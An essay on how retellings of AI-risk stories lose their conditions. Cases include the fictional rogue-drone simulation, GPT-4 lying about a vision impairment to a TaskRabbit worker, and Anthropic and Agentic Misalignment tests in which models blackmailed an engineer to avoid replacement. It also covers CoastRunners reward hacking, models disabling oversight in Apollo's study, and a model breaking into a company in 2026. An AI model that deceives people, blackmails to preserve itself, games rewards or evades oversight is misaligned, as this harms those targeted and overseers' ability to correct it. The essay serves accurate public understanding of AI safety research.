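A legislator who hears AI compared to the Manhattan Project knows it is a comparison and can dispute it. A claim that something happened is harder to dispute. Since 2023, journalists, campaigners and politicians have repeated claims that a military drone killed its operator, that GPT-4 tricked a worker into helping it, that an AI model tried to blackmail an engineer, and that people understand only 3% of how AI works. The drone killing never happened. The other three claims have real sources, but people who repeated them often left out the details a listener would need to judge them.

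### The drone that killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on the future of air combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater's report for the society, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, covered his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films.

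Hamilton reportedly described a "simulated test" in which an AI-controlled drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. He said the drone earned points for destroying sites, and killed the operator because the operator sometimes refused permission. When its trainers began taking away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. Hamilton was quoted using the first person and the past tense: "We were training it in simulation".

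The press picked up the story on 1 June, two days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The Guardian (2023) described "a virtual test staged by the US military". Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* includes a log of its corrections. That evening Vice put quotation marks around "Kills" and stressed that nobody had died. Overnight it added the Air Force's denial, and by 7:30 the next morning it reported that Hamilton "misspoke" and that the drone was a thought experiment from outside the military. Vice had explained the story by comparing it to the paperclip maximizer, which is also a thought experiment.

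An Air Force spokesperson said that Hamilton's comments had probably been "taken out of context", according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), but Hamilton blamed his own wording. If Robinson and Bridgewater quoted him accurately, his explanation is the better one, because "We trained the system" sounds like a report of something that happened in almost any context. Full Fact wrote in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run or find out where the thought experiment came from.

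Hamilton still defended the lesson, saying that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and didn't need to, because the story was clearly "a plausible outcome". But whether it is plausible depends on how the designers award points. If ten missile sites are worth 10 points each and the operator refuses three strikes, for example, it matters whether the system misses out on those 30 points.

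| What the drone does | Points for every site destroyed | Points only for approved strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator first, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 0 |
| The same, with a 50-point penalty for killing the operator | 50 | −50 |
| Destroys the tower first, then all ten sites | 100 | 0 |

The story works only under the first scoring rule. It also requires a drone that can fire without permission, because a drone that needed approval would gain nothing by killing the only person who could give it. A good reason to run a real simulation is that its builders would have to settle these details.

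The correction spread quickly but unevenly. Full Fact published its check on 2 June. Three days later, Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, checked an Instagram video that made the same claim. Other outlets made only partial corrections. The War Zone, a military news website, has a corrected headline that calls the drone a thought experiment, but the article's opening sentence still reports a simulated test. The Daily Wire's *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone ‘Killed’ Human Operator During Simulation Test* has a correction in the text but not in the headline. TweakTown's headline, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, presented the simulated death as real.

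The Royal Aeronautical Society added a correction to its website on 2 June, but a copy of Robinson and Bridgewater's article on the reading service Readwise doesn't include it, so people who read that copy still see the claim that the test took place. Nobody seems to have counted how many people saw the claim and how many saw the correction.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, test whether early versions could gather resources and copy themselves. OpenAI's technical report briefly described one exercise. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC's researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote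 that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

Vice's headline the next day was that GPT-4 had "hired" an unwitting worker. ARC soon published more detail showing that the model couldn't use a web browser by itself and that a researcher had carried out its actions. That June the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed the record and pointed out that a person had also suggested TaskRabbit. The model did write the messages and come up with the lie.

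OpenAI's short description left this out, so journalists can't be blamed for missing it. But they could have reported ARC's overall finding, in the same document, that the early versions were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own. The anecdote became much better known than this finding, although the tests were run to assess those abilities.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who campaigns for limits on AI, retold the story in his book *Nexus* in September 2024 as an example of AI manipulating people. In his version, GPT-4 itself goes to TaskRabbit and contacts the worker. The fuller account had already been public for more than a year, but mainly on ARC's website and in Mitchell's newsletter, which have far fewer readers than Harari's international bestseller.

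### Blackmail in an invented company

The blackmail story comes from two tests that people often treat as one. Anthropic described the first in May 2025 in a safety report on its model Claude Opus 4. The researchers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

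In an Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. It did so in 84% of runs, even when the emails it was given indicated that its replacement shared its values. The researchers had designed the test to leave it only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting replacement. Anthropic wrote that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers.

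TechCrunch ran the headline "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article explained that this happened in a test involving a fictional company, but anyone who read only the headline could think the model had repeatedly blackmailed Anthropic's own engineers.

The second test appeared that June in *Agentic Misalignment* by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who ran it on 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, the model controlled a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon and was having an affair.

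| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12%, in an adapted scenario |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9%, in an adapted scenario |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1%, in an adapted scenario |

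These rates depend heavily on the scenario. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, its rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still alarming after a direct instruction. The researchers wrote that they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

A follow-up by Francesca Gomez that autumn let ten models report their concern to an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from about 39% to about 1%. This suggests that the lack of alternatives explains much of the original result, and that companies could take practical steps against blackmail. By late 2025 Anthropic's newer models almost never blackmailed anyone in this test. They had also become better at recognizing tests, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour had really improved.

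Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords on 8 January 2026 that "we have already had a glimpse of what losing control looks like". As an example, he said that "in an experiment" an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail "its managing engineer" after learning that it faced shutdown (Hansard, 2026). He seems to have been describing the first test, because he mentioned an engineer.

Goldsmith said that it was an experiment, but he left out the invented company, the affair, the lack of alternatives and how often the model attempted blackmail. He also didn't mention that other companies' models had done the same or that newer models mostly didn't. Some of these omissions make the story sound worse than it was, because a listener could imagine that a real engineer at Anthropic received a threat. Others make it sound milder, because "attempted to blackmail" could refer to a single odd result, when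 the model had done it in most runs.

His description of the test as a glimpse of losing control is more of a stretch, because the researchers could stop the test at any time. The House of Lords Library's briefing for this debate uses the June study to illustrate misalignment. It says that the models misbehaved "when stress tested in a hypothetical corporate environment", and elsewhere that experts agree current systems can't undermine human control. Every peer in the room therefore had access to a fair version. Lord Clement-Jones gave even less detail in the same debate, saying that in experiments AI systems "have chosen their own preservation over human safety". He attributed this to Yoshua Bengio and did not describe any experiment. The minister's reply did not mention the blackmail test, so nobody supplied the missing details.

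### "Maybe we now like understand 3%"

Goldsmith also said that the chief executive of Anthropic had "admitted" that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. The remark comes from a podcast that Norway's sovereign wealth fund released in June 2024. In the transcript, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), Amodei describes interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and the interviewer asks whether this research will solve the problem that nobody knows how advanced models work. Amodei says he wouldn't say "solve", because the field is at the beginning, and adds, "Maybe we now like understand 3% of how they work."

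He added that researchers could already find features inside a model that correspond to complex concepts, such as hesitation or a genre of music, but had probably found only a small fraction of them. They also didn't understand how the features interact to produce a model's behaviour. He compared this to brain scans, which reveal something about a person but don't explain exactly why they acted as they did. When the interviewer asked whether people would ever fully understand the models, he said that progress was fast and he was optimistic.

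Amodei's 3% is best read as "very little so far", because he had not measured anything and it isn't clear what the 3% would be a percentage of. If he meant the share of features that researchers had found, someone could in principle estimate it, but understanding how the features work together is a separate problem.

García Martínez quotes the remark in her briefing advice as "Maybe we now like understand 3% of how they [AI systems] work." She names and links to the podcast, but calls it "recent" although it was almost a year old. In Goldsmith's speech, the quotation became "Maybe we … understand 3% of how" AI systems work. This version omits the word "now", which hinted that the figure was rising. By then the remark was 18 months old, and Amodei himself had said that progress in the field was fast.

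Goldsmith may have got the line from ControlAI. He clearly knew the campaign. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names him among the leaders of ControlAI's push for regulation, and CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes him in support of it. There he complained that senior figures in AI were "blowing the whistle" while governments were miles behind, and he used nearly the same words in the Lords. The phrase "AI systems" is another clue, because it appears in García Martínez's brackets and in Goldsmith's speech but not in Amodei's answer.

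The clue is weak, though, because anyone quoting the remark has to explain what "they" refers to, and "AI systems" is an obvious choice. Suppose 80% of people who took the line from ControlAI would write "AI systems", as would 40% of people who found it elsewhere. The wording would then only double the odds that it came from ControlAI. Lord Fairfax and Baroness Ritchie thanked ControlAI for its help in that debate, but Goldsmith didn't name a source for the remark. A link is likely enough to be worth checking, but the public record doesn't show one. A draft of the speech or an email from the campaign could show whether the remark came from ControlAI.

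### When real findings are dismissed

People also distort findings by dismissing them. The Air Force's denial of the drone story made it easy to dismiss real cases of machines gaming their scores as science fiction too. OpenAI had documented one in 2016, when it trained a program to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. The program got points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but scored about 20% more than human players on average. The boat harmed nobody and had no operator to turn against, but the case shows that a system can earn points in a way its designers didn't want, as in the first half of Hamilton's story.

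Readers can make too much of the clarifications about GPT-4 in the same way. A researcher did the clicking, so the exercise is poor evidence that the model could act alone. But it is still evidence that the model would lie to a stranger to complete a task, since no one is known to have suggested that it claim poor eyesight.

A common objection to the blackmail test is that the model was only playing a role. The emails contain a secret affair and a deadline, which make blackmail the obvious next step in the plot, and a model trained on fiction may simply have continued the story. Lynch and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing runs according to what Claude Opus 4 wrote about the scenario. It blackmailed in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. If it had been knowingly acting out a fictional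 story, one would expect more blackmail in the second group. But the researchers didn't control whether the model judged the scenario to be real, and whatever led it to that judgment might also have led it to blackmail, so the comparison doesn't rule out role play.

Whether the behaviour was role play may not matter much. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued for describing chatbots as role-playing, but warned that a system playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person with one. The incidents of 2026 made their point less hypothetical, since Claude Mythos 5 told itself it was in a simulation while breaking into a real company.

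Other people dismiss warnings as marketing, including some of the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed. She replied by naming people with nothing to sell, but a better test of a particular finding is whether others can reproduce it. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the attention the June study received, but it published the code, and Gomez used the scenario to test models from several companies, so readers no longer have to rely on Anthropic's account of the result.

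In the debate of 8 January, two speakers distorted the same warning in opposite directions. Ken McCallum of MI5 had spoken of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI, said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and added that it would be "reckless to ignore" the potential for harm. Lord Fairfax included the words "potential future" in his formal question, but he left them out when he quoted McCallum in his speech, which made the danger sound more immediate. Lord Leong replied that the warning was about responsibility, which made it sound milder and gave little sign that McCallum was worried about machines escaping human control.

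### Keeping the details

In all of these cases people lost the conditions more often than the fact that there had been a test.

| Retelling | The artificial setting | The conditions | The numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian on the drone | Kept, though there was no test | Partly kept | None existed |
| TweakTown's headline | Reduced to a "training exercise" | Lost | None existed |
| Harari on GPT-4 | Kept | Lost: a person suggested the website and did the clicking | Lost: the model failed overall |
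| Goldsmith on blackmail | Reduced to "an experiment" | Lost: no other way to avoid replacement | Lost: 84% of runs |
| Goldsmith on the 3% remark | Not applicable | Lost: the question, the date and the word "now" | Kept, though nobody had measured it |

Goldsmith quoted the 3% that Amodei had made up on the spot and left out the rate that researchers had measured, 84% of runs. This makes sense for a speaker, who can say "3%" without having to explain what a run is. It also fits the experiments on retelling, in which people drop whatever is hard to explain to the next person.

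Campaign advice can add to the problem. García Martínez recommends illustrating loss of control with a study by Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which models schemed against their developers. She often refers to an article about it in *The Times*, headlined "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down". The headline leaves out that the researchers had told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, and that it tried to disable its oversight in about 5% of runs. Parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles she brings to meetings, so they may have the headline in front of them when they write a speech.

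She also urges campaigners to be honest and not to aim to be "the slickest advocate", and warns them against pitches that are "dense with detail". These two pieces of advice can conflict, because a campaigner who leaves out the conditions to keep a story short may give a false impression without saying anything untrue.

Researchers can make it harder for a test's conditions to get lost in the retelling. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals. The paper recommends proper control conditions and more care with words that imply human motives. Mitchell's work on GPT-4 suggests another remedy, which is to publish the full record of a test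 along with the anecdote. If OpenAI had done this in March 2023, journalists would have known from the start about the researcher at the keyboard.

Corrections work best when they are attached to the claim itself. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the drone passage on his blog and later added directly beneath it that this had turned out to be a thought experiment (Willison, 2023). Anyone who copies the whole post also copies the correction. The Royal Aeronautical Society posted its notice on its own website, which did not change the copies already made.

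Speakers have less room than researchers, but they don't need much to describe a test accurately. The Lords Library conveyed the artificial setting of the blackmail study in eight words. Goldsmith's description took 23 words, and he could have included the most important details in 20: "In an invented office with no other way to avoid replacement, Anthropic's model tried blackmail in 84% of test runs."
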